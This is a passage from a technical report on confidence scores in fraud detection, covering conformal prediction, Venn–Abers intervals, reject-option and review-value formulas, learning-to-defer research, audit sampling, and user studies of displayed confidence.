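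### Prediction sets from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, the method that Chen and colleagues build on, takes a different route. It gives each case a set of plausible labels, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold back $n$ past cases with known outcomes from training.
2. Give each one a nonconformity score, which measures how badly its true label fits the model's prediction. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
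3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, such as 10%, and find the threshold $\hat{q}$, which is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of the scores. With 99 cases and $\alpha$ at 10%, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new case, try each label in turn and keep every label whose nonconformity score is at or below $\hat{q}$.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. This holds for any model, however poor its percentages, provided that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The guarantee holds because the new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n + 1$ scores. With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, it falls in the lowest 90% of ranks at least 90% of the time.

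When only 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, though, a system that labelled every payment "legitimate" would satisfy the guarantee with 99.9% coverage. Chen and colleagues therefore use a class-conditional version, which sets one threshold from past frauds and another from past legitimate cases. Suppose a payment keeps the label "fraud" if its fraud probability is 20% or more, and keeps "legitimate" if that probability is 40% or less. A payment at 3% then gets only "legitimate", and one at 85% gets only "fraud". The camera order, at 30%, gets both labels, so it is a natural case to send to a person.

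Under the guarantee, 90% of real frauds will have "fraud" in their set and 90% of legitimate payments will have "legitimate" in theirs. This is easy to mistake for confidence in a single decision. As with the false positive rates behind Amazon's scores, the chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent depends on the base rate. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a payment marked only "fraud" might have about a 1% chance of being fraudulent. Designers can choose a much smaller error rate for legitimate payments, but a screen should never present the coverage level as the system's confidence in a particular case.

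The coverage guarantee also holds only on average. In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) point out that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual case without further assumptions about the data. They find that how often the sets miss the true answer depends on the model's confidence, and they design a variant for cases where the model is confident but wrong. They tested it on images, where nobody was adapting to the system as fraudsters might.

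The coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration samples. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky set of held-back cases can give poor coverage without violating the usual guarantee. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the distribution of actual coverage, which can be used to calculate this risk. With a 90% target and only 20 past frauds, about 5% of calibration samples would lead to actual coverage of frauds below roughly 78%. With 2,000 frauds, that figure rises to about 89%.

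Having few frauds can also make the prediction sets too large. With 20 frauds, the threshold for fraud is the second-largest nonconformity score. Two frauds that the model confidently classified as honest are enough to raise it, so the label "fraud" stays in the set for many honest payments. Chen and colleagues report that existing methods produce needlessly large sets for this reason. A reviewer then sees "could be either" so often that the set no longer helps them choose which cases to examine.

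*Temporal Graph Prototype-conditioned Conformal Prediction for Fraud Detection* reports that its method reached the target coverage on four fraud benchmarks with smaller prediction sets than the alternatives. The smaller sets are encouraging, but the result is weaker evidence about live use, because benchmarks come with labels and a bank has to wait for them.

Fraud breaks the assumption of exchangeability most directly, because fraudsters change their behaviour in response to what gets blocked. Coverage can fall far below its target when the data change, as a medical example shows. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied conformal prediction with a 90% target to five models for chronic kidney disease. Coverage ranged from 80% to 98% on test patients from the original dataset, but only from 21% to 25% on patients from a different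 dataset. That change was abrupt and fraud may change more gradually, but the output included no warning that the guarantee no longer held.

Some versions of the method adjust the error rate as outcomes come in, to keep coverage near its target over the long run. In fraud detection, outcomes come in late, so the correction would lag behind a new fraud scheme by about as long as customers take to complain.

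### Venn–Abers intervals

A reviewer who wants a percentage instead of a set of labels needs a different method. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers predictors*, proposed one that produces two probabilities for each case, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out the steps. The system labels the new case "legitimate", adds it to the held-back cases, runs isotonic regression, and takes the new case's fraud probability as $p_0$. It then repeats the calculation with the new case labelled "fraud" to get $p_1$, and the two probabilities form an interval.

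Suppose the new case falls on a step of the staircase with 20 past cases, 17 of them fraud, and adding it does not change where the step begins or ends. Then $p_0 = 17/21$, or 81.0%, and $p_1 = 18/21$, or 85.7%. If the step had 2,000 past cases, 1,700 of them fraud, both would round to 85.0%. A wide interval therefore means that a single case can still shift the estimate. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the width as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (2023) gives such intervals with individual predictions about machine maintenance, so users can tell when the probability itself is uncertain.

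If the screen has room for only one number, a common formula merges the two ends:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

For the 20 cases this gives 81.8%, slightly more cautious than 85%.

Sources disagree about what the interval guarantees. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), a comparison of calibration methods, states that it is guaranteed to contain the true probability. The example above shows that this can't be right. Its interval of 81.0% to 85.7% is far narrower than the Wilson interval of 64.0% to 94.8% for the same 20 cases, and a true rate of 75% would be compatible with the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* states more carefully that the interval contains a calibrated prediction. The end computed with the case's real label is calibrated, but nobody knows which end that is until the case is resolved. This guarantee also requires exchangeability, so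 drift undermines it in the same way.

The Wilson interval is the better one to display beside "from 17 of 20 similar past cases", because it shows how far the real rate could be from 85%, which the reviewer is likely to want to know.

### Percentages written by a language model

A fraud system can also use a language model to write up its findings, and the report may include a confidence figure. A classifier computes its figure from a payment's features by a fixed rule, and an analyst can check its figures against outcomes and correct them. A language model that writes "I am 85% confident" generates the number as likely text, like the rest of the sentence. Unless the model copies the number from a calculation, the number may not be based on any count of past cases, and rewording the request may change it for the same payment.

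*Trust Triangle* (2026) describes a card-fraud system that tries to keep scoring separate from written explanation. A neural network learns to reconstruct normal transactions, and the system treats any transaction it reconstructs badly as suspicious. The system calculates a risk score for the transaction and an impact score for each feature from the size of the errors. A language model then writes a case report from these scores and retrieved documents. *Trust Triangle* warns that passing a model's raw output to a language model can amplify the first model's uncertainty and produce fluent explanations without statistical support.

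Even here, the word "confidence" needs care. The system computes a "Feature Confidence Score" as a weighted sum:

$$0.4 \times \text{consistency} + 0.4 \times \text{validity} + 0.2 \times \text{consensus}$$

Consistency measures how closely three explanation methods agree about one feature, and consensus measures how closely they agree about the ranking of all features. Validity measures how clearly the feature's reconstruction errors differ between fraudulent and normal transactions. The developers chose how much each measure counts toward the score. A score of 0.85 therefore means that the evidence for a feature's importance is fairly strong, but someone reading it in a written report could easily mistake it for an 85% chance of fraud.

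*Trust Triangle* says that its neural network provides "calibrated uncertainty estimates". It supports this by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off each time, and by measuring performance on 200 resampled versions of the data. These checks show how stable the results are, but a stable figure can still be consistently wrong. Only comparing the figures with actual outcomes would reveal such an error.

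Published comparisons between the percentages that language models write about fraud cases and the actual outcomes are hard to find. An organisation could make its own comparison by storing the percentages for a few thousand cases, waiting for the outcomes and building a reliability table. It would need a new table whenever it changed the model or the instructions, because the old one would describe percentages produced by the previous setup. It would be simpler to have the language model copy the calibrated percentage and its data basis into the report, and have ordinary software check that the copied figures match the originals.

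## Which cases are worth opening

The proposal advises reviewers to open the least certain cases first. This works well under some conditions, but even if every confidence score is accurate, it can lead reviewers to skip the cases where they would save the most money.

### Chow's reject option

The advice has a mathematical basis in the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. A classifier with a reject option can decline to label a case and pass it to a person. Suppose that every wrong automatic decision costs 1, every review costs $c$, and the reviewer is always right. If the system has to decide alone, it should choose the more likely label, and it will then be wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraud probability. A review pays for itself when that expected error is at least $c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020)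 writes the two-label rule in a form equivalent to this:

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{legitimate,} & p < c \\ \text{review,} & c \le p \le 1 - c \\ \text{fraud,} & p > 1 - c \end{cases}$$

With $c = 0.2$, people review every case with a fraud probability from 20% to 80%. The saving from review is greatest at 50% and shrinks towards 20% and 80%, so in this model a reviewer should start with the lowest-confidence cases.

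The 2020 paper shows that Chow's rule does not need exact probabilities. An error matters only if it pushes a case across a threshold. With $c = 0.2$, for example, the system labels a case as fraud whether its probability is 88% or 96%. This answers the objection in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. However, if the band contains more cases than staff can open, somebody has to rank them, and errors that change the ranking matter too.

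Chow's rule also treats every mistake as equally expensive, but in fraud the cost of a mistake varies, and so does the cost of a review. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the model with one fixed cost of rejection, while *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost depends on the case.

### What a review is worth

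Let $L$ be the loss if a fraud goes through, $C$ the cost of blocking a legitimate customer, and $r$ the cost of a review. Automatic approval costs $pL$ on average, and automatic blocking costs $(1-p)C$. A system that always takes the cheaper action therefore pays the smaller of the two. A perfect reviewer makes neither mistake, so a review costs only $r$. Its value is the difference:

$$V = \min\big(pL,\ (1-p)C\big) - r$$

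Three invented cases, each with a review cost of $4, show how far this can depart from confidence:

| Case | Fraud probability | $L$ | $C$ | Expected cost of approving | Expected cost of blocking | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone top-up | 50% | $20 | $10 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| Bank transfer | 5% | $5,000 | $50 | $250.00 | $47.50 | $43.50 |
| Gift card order | 97% | $300 | $50 | $291.00 | $1.50 | −$2.50 |

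The system is 95% confident that the bank transfer is legitimate. A user who opens only low-confidence cases will skip it and open the phone top-up, where a review gains a dollar. The gift card order isn't worth opening, because blocking it is almost certainly right and a mistake would cost little.

Blocking the transfer automatically is cheaper than approving it automatically, even though it is probably legitimate. The review saves $43.50, mainly by letting the 19 in 20 customers who are honest make their transfer. If the system instead approved everything it labelled legitimate, a perfect review would save $246, which is $250 minus the $4 cost of the review.

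The saving peaks where approving and blocking have the same expected cost, at a fraud probability of

$$p^* = \frac{C}{L + C}$$

A review is worth most at a fraud probability of 33% for the phone top-up and about 1% for the transfer. Under the cost estimates for the online merchant described earlier, this peak is at 21%, where rejection became cheaper than approval. The peak falls at 50%, where confidence is lowest, only when $L$ and $C$ are equal. A review is worth its cost when $p$ lies between $r/L$ and $1 - r/C$. That range runs from 20% to 60% for the top-up and from 0.08% to 92% for the transfer, where a mistake is expensive enough to justify a review at nearly every level of confidence.

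Amazon uses a rule of this general type. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in production there that combines several risk scores and decides whether to pass an order or send it to an investigator. They warn against the obvious shortcut of multiplying the fraud probability by the order's value and investigating anything above a cutoff. With a cutoff of $50, a $5,000 order would go to an investigator at a fraud probability of just over 1%, and many honest customers would wait for expensive goods. Their own rule also counts the profit margin $m$, the investigation cost $r$, and the friction $f$, which is the cost of annoying an honest customer. If the loss on a fraudulent order is the price less the margin, the rule passes an order of value $v$ when its fraud probability is below

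$$\frac{mv + r + f}{v + f}$$

With a 10% margin, an investigation cost of $4 and friction of $20, the limit is 41% for a $50 order, 14% for a $500 order and 10.4% for a $5,000 order. It never falls below the 10% margin, however expensive the order.

But that floor comes from a debatable assumption. The cost table that Butler and colleagues use assigns no profit to an honest order sent to an investigator, as if the sale were lost. If the customer still completed the purchase after the check, the limit for the $5,000 order would be about 0.5%, and investigators would see nearly all such orders. Whether to open an expensive, probably honest case can therefore depend on whether customers accept the delay.

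### When the reviewer makes mistakes

So far the reviewer has been perfect. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches a share $h$ of frauds and wrongly refuses a share $w$ of legitimate cases. The value of a review becomes

$$V = \min\big(pL,\ (1-p)C\big) - p(1-h)L - (1-p)wC - r$$

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) gives figures to try in this formula. It simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, where settled transfers cannot be reversed. Its simulated analysts stop 85% of account takeovers, in which a criminal controls the victim's account, but only 55% of scams that trick victims into sending the money themselves. Account takeovers leave traces such as an unfamiliar device, while a scam victim has authorised the payment. In both cases the analysts wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments. These rates are assumptions with no published data behind them, so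 they illustrate the formula but are little evidence of how real analysts perform.

If the suspected fraud in the $5,000 transfer is an account takeover, the value of a review drops from $43.50 to $4.58. If it is a scam, the value is −$70.43, because the analyst would let through 45% of the frauds, which costs more than blocking every such transfer. A reviewer must catch about 83% of the frauds to break even. But the same analyst would save about $132 if the system would otherwise have approved the transfer automatically. Whether a review is worthwhile therefore depends on both the reviewer's skill and what the system would have done alone.

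*Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* reports that teams of people and AI can outperform people alone but often don't outperform the AI alone. Gathering new facts about a case can improve the team's chances of doing so, but it costs money. In a bank-fraud example from *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), a bank can pay for the account's recent transactions or for a report on the device. Either is worth buying only if the expected gain in accuracy covers its fee.

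### Four ways to order a queue

A fraud team might sort its queue by highest fraud probability, lowest confidence, highest expected loss ($pL$), or greatest expected gain from a person ($V$). With time for one review and a perfect reviewer, the three cases above come out as follows:

| Ordering | Case opened first | Value of that review |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fraud probability | Gift card order (97%) | −$2.50 |
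| Lowest confidence | Phone top-up (50%) | $1.00 |
| Highest expected loss | Gift card order ($291) | −$2.50 |
| Greatest gain from a person | Bank transfer | $43.50 |

Three hand-picked cases prove only that the orderings can disagree. The first three are not mistakes in themselves, though. Each gives the right order in some workplaces, depending on what happens to the cases that nobody opens. If reviews cost the same and reviewers are perfect, the gains are:

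| What happens to an unopened case | Gain from a review | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| The system approves it | $pL - r$ | Highest expected loss |
| The fraud flag stands | $(1-p)C - r$ | Highest expected harm to an honest person |
| The system takes the cheaper action | $\min(pL, (1-p)C) - r$ | Greatest gain from a person |

When unopened cases are approved and every fraud costs the same, the cases with the highest expected loss are those most likely to be fraudulent. When flags stand unless somebody overturns them and every wrongful flag does the same harm, the best order is to review the flagged cases with the lowest confidence first. The proposal makes the most sense in this second situation, as in a welfare office where staff tend to accept the system's flags and reviews are meant to find wrongly flagged claimants.

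Wrong flags seldom cause equal harm. Suppose one flag has 90% confidence and would cost an honest claimant $8,000 in housing support, and another has 80% confidence and would cost an honest claimant a $500 supplement. The expected harm is $800 for the first and $100 for the second, so the more confident flag is more worth opening. Opening flags also doesn't catch fraud that the system never flagged.

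The order of review matters more when staff are short. *Non-Parametric Stochastic Sequential Assignment With Random Arrival Times* (2021) assumes that reviewers can open at most $n$ alerts in a period. It values a caught fraud by some function of its amount and a false alarm at zero, which matches the first row of the table and leaves out harm to honest customers. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) instead measures the expected share of frauds that inspectors catch when they can open a fraction $k$ of all transactions, so a $20 fraud counts as much as a $5,000 one. In *A new perspective on classification* (2022), Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues argue that training a model to classify cases is the wrong goal when investigators can open only a few. They trained a model to rank cases directly for expected profit at the available capacity,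 and it made more profit than a classification approach across a range of applications.

The timing of reviews also matters. On Pix, a bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulation any payment that nobody has reviewed by then goes through. Zeimarani and colleagues found that scheduling the same analyst hours to match the flow of payments cut the share of expired alerts from 52% to 2%. With six analysts, a fixed pair of thresholds did better than a rule that sent fewer payments to review as the queue grew, but it had no advantage with three analysts.

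### Learning to defer

Ranking by the gain from a person requires an estimate of how well that person would do on the case. Learning to defer is a family of methods that make this estimate from records of past decisions. In the version that Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, build on, one model estimates the fraud probability $p$ and another estimates $q_j$, the probability that analyst $j$ would judge the case correctly. If mistakes cost the same and nobody is short of time, the system keeps the case when

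$$\max(p, 1-p) > q_j \quad \text{for every analyst } j$$

and otherwise gives it to the analyst with the highest $q_j$. A system that is 90% confident would still hand a case to an analyst with a 95% chance of being right. One that is only 55% confident would keep a case on which every analyst does no better than a coin toss. By contrast, rejection learning, the research name for methods in the tradition of Chow's rule, considers only the system's confidence.

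Records of many analysts judging the same fraud cases are scarce, so most of this research simulates them. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a public dataset in which 50 synthetic fraud analysts judge applications for bank accounts. The applications are also synthetic, produced by a generator trained on real, anonymised ones. The researchers simulated each analyst's decisions by flipping the true label with a probability that depended on the application's features and the model's score. Some analysts relied heavily on the score, some used few features, and some were more likely to wrongly reject older applicants.

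In one comparison of ways to assign cases, the simplest method sorted each batch by fraud score, declined the top 5% automatically, gave the next-highest cases to randomly chosen analysts until their time ran out, and accepted the rest. Two other methods also predicted each analyst's mistakes and assigned cases accordingly. The researchers weighted a missed fraud about 19 times as heavily as a wrongful rejection. With a mixed team of analysts, the simple method did best in all 16 set-ups and cut the weighted total of errors by 16 to 19% compared with the model alone. Predicting analysts' mistakes did better only with teams whose behaviour was easier to model, such as teams that mostly agreed with the score.

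This result counts against the idea that deferral should always account for the person. Alves and colleagues suggest that the records contained too few frauds to learn how each analyst handled them. The simple method also benefited from sending analysts the cases just below the point where a review saves most, provided that the scores were close to true probabilities. At those costs, accepting and rejecting are equally expensive at a fraud probability of about 5%, roughly the score at the automatic-decline cutoff.

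In the later 2024 paper, Alves and colleagues report better results for DeCCaF, a method that learns from the whole team's decisions and then divides each batch so that nobody exceeds their capacity. Nine synthetic analysts and a classifier shared the alerts in six scenarios, which varied the number of alerts and the relative cost of missed frauds and wrongful rejections. In one scenario, with a missed fraud costing 1, the cost of errors per 100 alerts was 4.58 when the classifier decided everything, 4.0 with random assignment, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. The average reduction in the cost of errors across all scenarios was 8.4%. DeCCaF clearly beat random assignment in five scenarios but did no better in the sixth, where wrongful rejections cost least and alerts were fewest. In that scenario, the models of the analysts could not reliably rank them by how likely they were to be right, even with about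 2,900 past decisions from each person.

More recently, Alves, Leitão and colleagues reported in *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making* that the best deferral method changes substantially with the analysts available. Learned assignments also get worse when the data changes, so Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose switching between assignment policies according to uncertainty. They report that two methods of this kind outperformed existing ones on fraud detection. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with congestion, where sending a case to an expert is less worthwhile because the queue is already long.

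The gains are plausible, but they mostly measure how well an algorithm can learn simulated behaviour. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) acknowledges that it includes no evaluation with real human experts, and that research in the field usually assumes expert behaviour is fixed. Real analysts get tired, learn from each other, and change how they work once they notice which cases they receive.

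### Letting users choose or routing cases automatically

Automatic routing is attractive because a computer can calculate how much each case is worth examining as it arrives, which a reviewer cannot reasonably do by eye. The calculation combines the amount at stake, the cost of a wrongful block and the reviewer's likely accuracy. A reviewer who sees only "95% likely to be legitimate" could not tell that the bank transfer is the case in the queue most worth examining. Automatic routing also saves the time spent choosing. A reviewer who takes 20 seconds on each of 100 cases to decide which to open uses 33 minutes before examining any of them. Junior analysts at the online merchant could have decided roughly 33 payments in that time.

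On the other hand, some of the quantities in the formula aren't in the system's data. A caseworker may know that suspending a payment would leave a family unable to pay rent, which makes $C$ much higher than the standard figure. An analyst who heard about a new scheme that morning has a better estimate of $p$ for matching payments than the system does. Routing also needs past decisions by the people working that day, which a small office or a new team won't have. DeCCaF and the rival method both did noticeably worse with less training data.

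Routing can also affect analysts' careers. Alves and colleagues note that a system might send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured accuracy would then fall while a colleague with easy cases looked better. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly selected cases, to assess them fairly and to retrain the system as people's behaviour changes.

Neither FiFAR nor DeCCaF compares routing with letting analysts pick their own cases, so the choice between the two approaches has to be made mainly by argument. A sensible compromise would be to sort the queue by the estimated value of a review and let analysts move cases up when they have information the system lacks. The screen would have to show the amount at stake beside the fraud probability so that analysts could judge the proposed order.

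### Why confident errors stay hidden

All four orderings leave some cases unopened, and if reviewers use the system's confidence to choose cases, the unopened ones will be those with the highest confidence. The organisation then learns least about these cases. In the queueing model of *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, for example, the system receives the right answer only after an expert completes a review. Complaints from cardholders supply only some of the missing answers.

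The gang described earlier, whose orders look honest enough to get a fraud probability of 1%, would benefit from this. Nobody opens its orders, and when developers retrain the model on records that count the undisputed ones as legitimate, the model becomes even more confident that such orders are legitimate. Butler and colleagues observe that fraudsters also deliberately probe a system until they find what it lets through, so fraudulent orders gather just below the threshold at which orders go to investigators. FraudFox gives known outcomes near that threshold more weight in training, but this helps only once somebody has discovered that the orders were fraudulent.

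A direct way to test high confidence scores is to open a random sample of the cases that received them, as some welfare agencies already do with claims. The sample has to be random because cases that a reviewer finds suspicious would not represent the rest. It is also better to hide the score until the reviewer has decided, because someone who knows that a case is "99% likely to be legitimate" may only glance at it and accept the score without testing it.

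How many cases does this take? If a share $e$ of the confident outputs is wrong, the chance that $n$ random checks all miss the problem is $(1-e)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, an organisation needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)}$$

| Share of confident outputs that are wrong | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single error does not prove the stated confidence wrong, since about three of 59 flags marked 95% should turn out to be mistaken. If only 70% of such flags were really fraud, as in the invented reliability table from the previous section, 59 checks would find about 18 mistakes. A few dozen checks can therefore reveal gross overconfidence, but to estimate an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point, an organisation would have to check about 1,800 cases.

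At $4 a review, the 299 checks would cost $1,196. If 1% of 50,000 confident approvals were fraudulent, at an average loss of $100, the hidden loss would be $50,000. But 299 checks are enough only if reviewers recognise every fraud they examine. If they catch only 55%, as in PixSim's scams, they need 544 checks.

Fraud among approved card payments may be well under 0.1%, so a plain random sample would consist almost entirely of honest purchases. Sampling large payments and those just below the review threshold at a higher rate is more efficient, provided the choice within each group is still random. The organisation then has to weight the results. If it checks one in five large payments and one in 50 small ones, each fraud it finds counts as five in the large group and 50 in the small group.

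## Experiments with members of the public on displayed confidence

Most experiments on displayed confidence use people recruited online, who are cheaper and easier to find than fraud analysts. Participants spend ten to thirty minutes on short tasks, such as guessing a stranger's income, and see a computer's prediction for each one. Unlike the interviews with fraud experts, these experiments measure what people do when they see a confidence percentage.

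### Choosing by confidence in an income task

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Several later studies copied this income task. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Beside each fact was a number showing how many in ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more, gaining 5 cents for each correct final answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one.

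For each case, participants made their own prediction before they saw anything from the system. Half of them then read how often the system was right about similar people, for example "8 times out of 10". The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated. Participants then chose between their own prediction and the system's, and learned immediately which was right.

Half of the participants could see the system's prediction, and the rest had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing it. The second group's task is close to what fraud reviewers would do under the proposal, which is to use a confidence score to decide which cases to leave to the system.

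Participants who saw no confidence score chose the system's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw a score relied on the system significantly more when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to rely on it less when confidence was below 60%. The pattern was the same with blind delegation.

However, final accuracy did not improve. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, and the system was right 75% of the time. People who saw the confidence figures did not beat the system on its least certain cases, although Zhang and colleagues had expected them to.

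Some arithmetic explains why. When there are only two possible answers and the person and the system disagree, exactly one of them is right. If $a$ is the system's accuracy on a group of cases and $h$ is the person's accuracy on the same cases, then

$$a - h = P(\text{only the system is right}) - P(\text{only the person is right})$$

The system is therefore right in most disagreements whenever $a$ is greater than $h$. In this experiment it was more accurate than the participants at every level of confidence, although the gap was smaller on uncertain cases. Suppose the system is right on 55 of 100 low-confidence cases and people are right on 52. Someone who decides all 100 themselves gets three fewer right than the system would have, even though they were right to doubt it. At high confidence, participants did better to follow the system, but they already agreed with it on most cases, so they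 had little to gain.

The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by removing marital status, the most informative attribute, from the system's data and telling participants that they had this extra information, but it made no significant difference. Marital status added little accuracy, since the system scored 83% on ordinary test data without it and 84% with it. A fraud analyst who phones a cardholder may learn something far more useful. Low confidence is a good reason to send a case to a person only if that person can judge it better than the system.

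In a second experiment, nine people saw a SHAP chart explaining each prediction instead of a confidence figure. Their reliance on the system did not vary with its confidence, and their final accuracy did not improve. Nine people are too few for a conclusive result, but it suggests caution about the fraud experts' preference for explanations over percentages. The researchers show two uncertain cases in which marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income. They suspect participants found this reason sensible and saw no cause for doubt, since it would often appear in confident predictions too.

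### Percentages, frequencies and plots

Zhang and colleagues expressed confidence as a frequency because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Everyone who saw confidence saw the same wording, so the experiment does not show whether "8 times out of 10" works better than "80%". Rounding to tenths would be a poor choice for fraud. Flags with 96% and 99.9% confidence would both become "10 times out of 10", although one in 25 would be wrong at 96% and one in 1,000 at 99.9%.

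*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) directly compares formats. Participants recruited on the research platform Prolific did one of three tasks: predicting incomes, predicting whether students would pass, or judging credit risk from a German dataset of 1,000 applicants. Each person judged 40 cases and got immediate feedback. The system was right on 88% of the income cases, 82% of the student cases and 76% of the credit cases.

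In the first experiment, 445 people saw either no prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with a plotted estimate of its certainty. The prediction raised accuracy substantially. Adding the certainty estimate raised it slightly more, though the difference was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.049$). The estimate also made people's self-confidence a better guide to whether they were right, and they took no longer to decide. Accuracy was lowest on the credit task, where the system also performed worst.

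This result is compatible with that of the income experiment, despite the apparent conflict. Zhang and colleagues showed confidence figures to 36 people and withheld them from another 36, whereas Marusich and colleagues had about 150 people in each condition and could detect a much smaller effect. The improvement may also have come mainly from participants following a system that was more accurate than they were. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw certainty estimates were more accurate than the system, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw predictions alone.

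The second experiment showed each of 600 people one of four displays. Some saw a single estimate and others a range or distribution, drawn either as a needle on a dial or as a plot of dots. The researchers expected distributions to work better than single estimates, and dots to work better than needles because dots show the shape of a distribution. Neither choice had a significant effect on accuracy. For a simple decision with two answers, a designer can probably choose between these plots based on space and taste.

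The researchers produced these distributions by making 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recording how much the system's output varied among them. A wide spread meant that small changes to the input could change the output. Unlike the Wilson interval described earlier, the spread did not reflect how many past cases supported the estimate. The result therefore does not settle whether a fraud screen should show an interval, and it gives little indication of whether reviewers would treat "17 of 20" differently from "1,700 of 2,000".

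The evidence that the estimates were calibrated is also weaker than it looks. Marusich and colleagues checked the estimates against the true answers and found low Brier scores for correct predictions and high ones for wrong predictions. Almost any classifier would produce this result, because the squared error is below 0.25 when the system gives the true answer a probability above 50%, and above 0.25 when that probability is below 50%. The check does not show that estimates of 80% were right 80% of the time.

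Neither study tested verbal labels such as "low confidence". With a label, the reader has to guess whether "high" starts at 70% or 99%.

### Percentages that are wrong or misread

Nizri and colleagues tested whether people act differently when confidence figures are more accurate, using the rain and loan models described earlier. In the rain task, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw the chance of rain, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In the loan task, 175 people acted as loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the system's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. Everyone worked through 20 cases and saw the real outcome after each one.

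Recalibrating the percentages hardly changed how closely people's ratings followed them. The correlation was slightly higher in the rain task and slightly lower in the loan task. Trust ratings did not differ significantly either, possibly because the original errors averaged less than 10 percentage points, and correcting them may not be enough to move someone's rating from 4 to 5. Undersampled fraud data can produce errors of 80 percentage points, which would be much harder to overlook.

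People may also misread a correct percentage. Prospect theory, a theory of how people make decisions under risk, holds that they treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. It describes the perceived probability as

$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\left(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, a value Nizri and colleagues took from an international survey, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 1% feels like 3.6%. They therefore tried reversing the distortion by displaying a figure that people would perceive as the true one. When they corrected the calibrated percentages this way, people's ratings followed the system's figures significantly more closely in both tasks than with calibration alone.

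In fraud detection, this correction would display a true 79% chance of fraud as about 90%. The displayed figure would contradict its data basis, "79 of 100 similar past cases", and would no longer match what a reviewer found by counting outcomes. Correlation also measures whether people follow the system, and following it is not always desirable. A reviewer who left all flags marked 90% unexamined would miss 21 wrong flags in every 100, instead of the 10 they would expect from the figure.

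A 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, which Nizri and colleagues cite, found that systems that overstated their confidence could improve people's accuracy. This can work when the system is more accurate than the people it advises and they ignore it too often. But when the purpose of a review is to find the system's mistakes, exaggerated confidence makes those mistakes harder to spot.

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they see enough of its mistakes. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots for one second, saw the system's answer about which colour had more dots, and judged whether that answer was right. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so the only useful clue was the system's stated confidence. Participants learned the correct answer immediately after each of 50 trials. One group saw a standard confidence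 signal, and the others saw one that was too high, too low, or reversed (low confidence meant the answer was probably right).

| Confidence signal | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident signal, the best rule was to accept answers only when the stated confidence was above 75%. Participants accepted 62% of the system's errors in the first ten trials but 19% in the last ten. The reversed signal was much harder. By the end, 44% of that group were still no more than 60% accurate, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

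Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the stated confidence $c$ into a perceived chance $v$ that the system is right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

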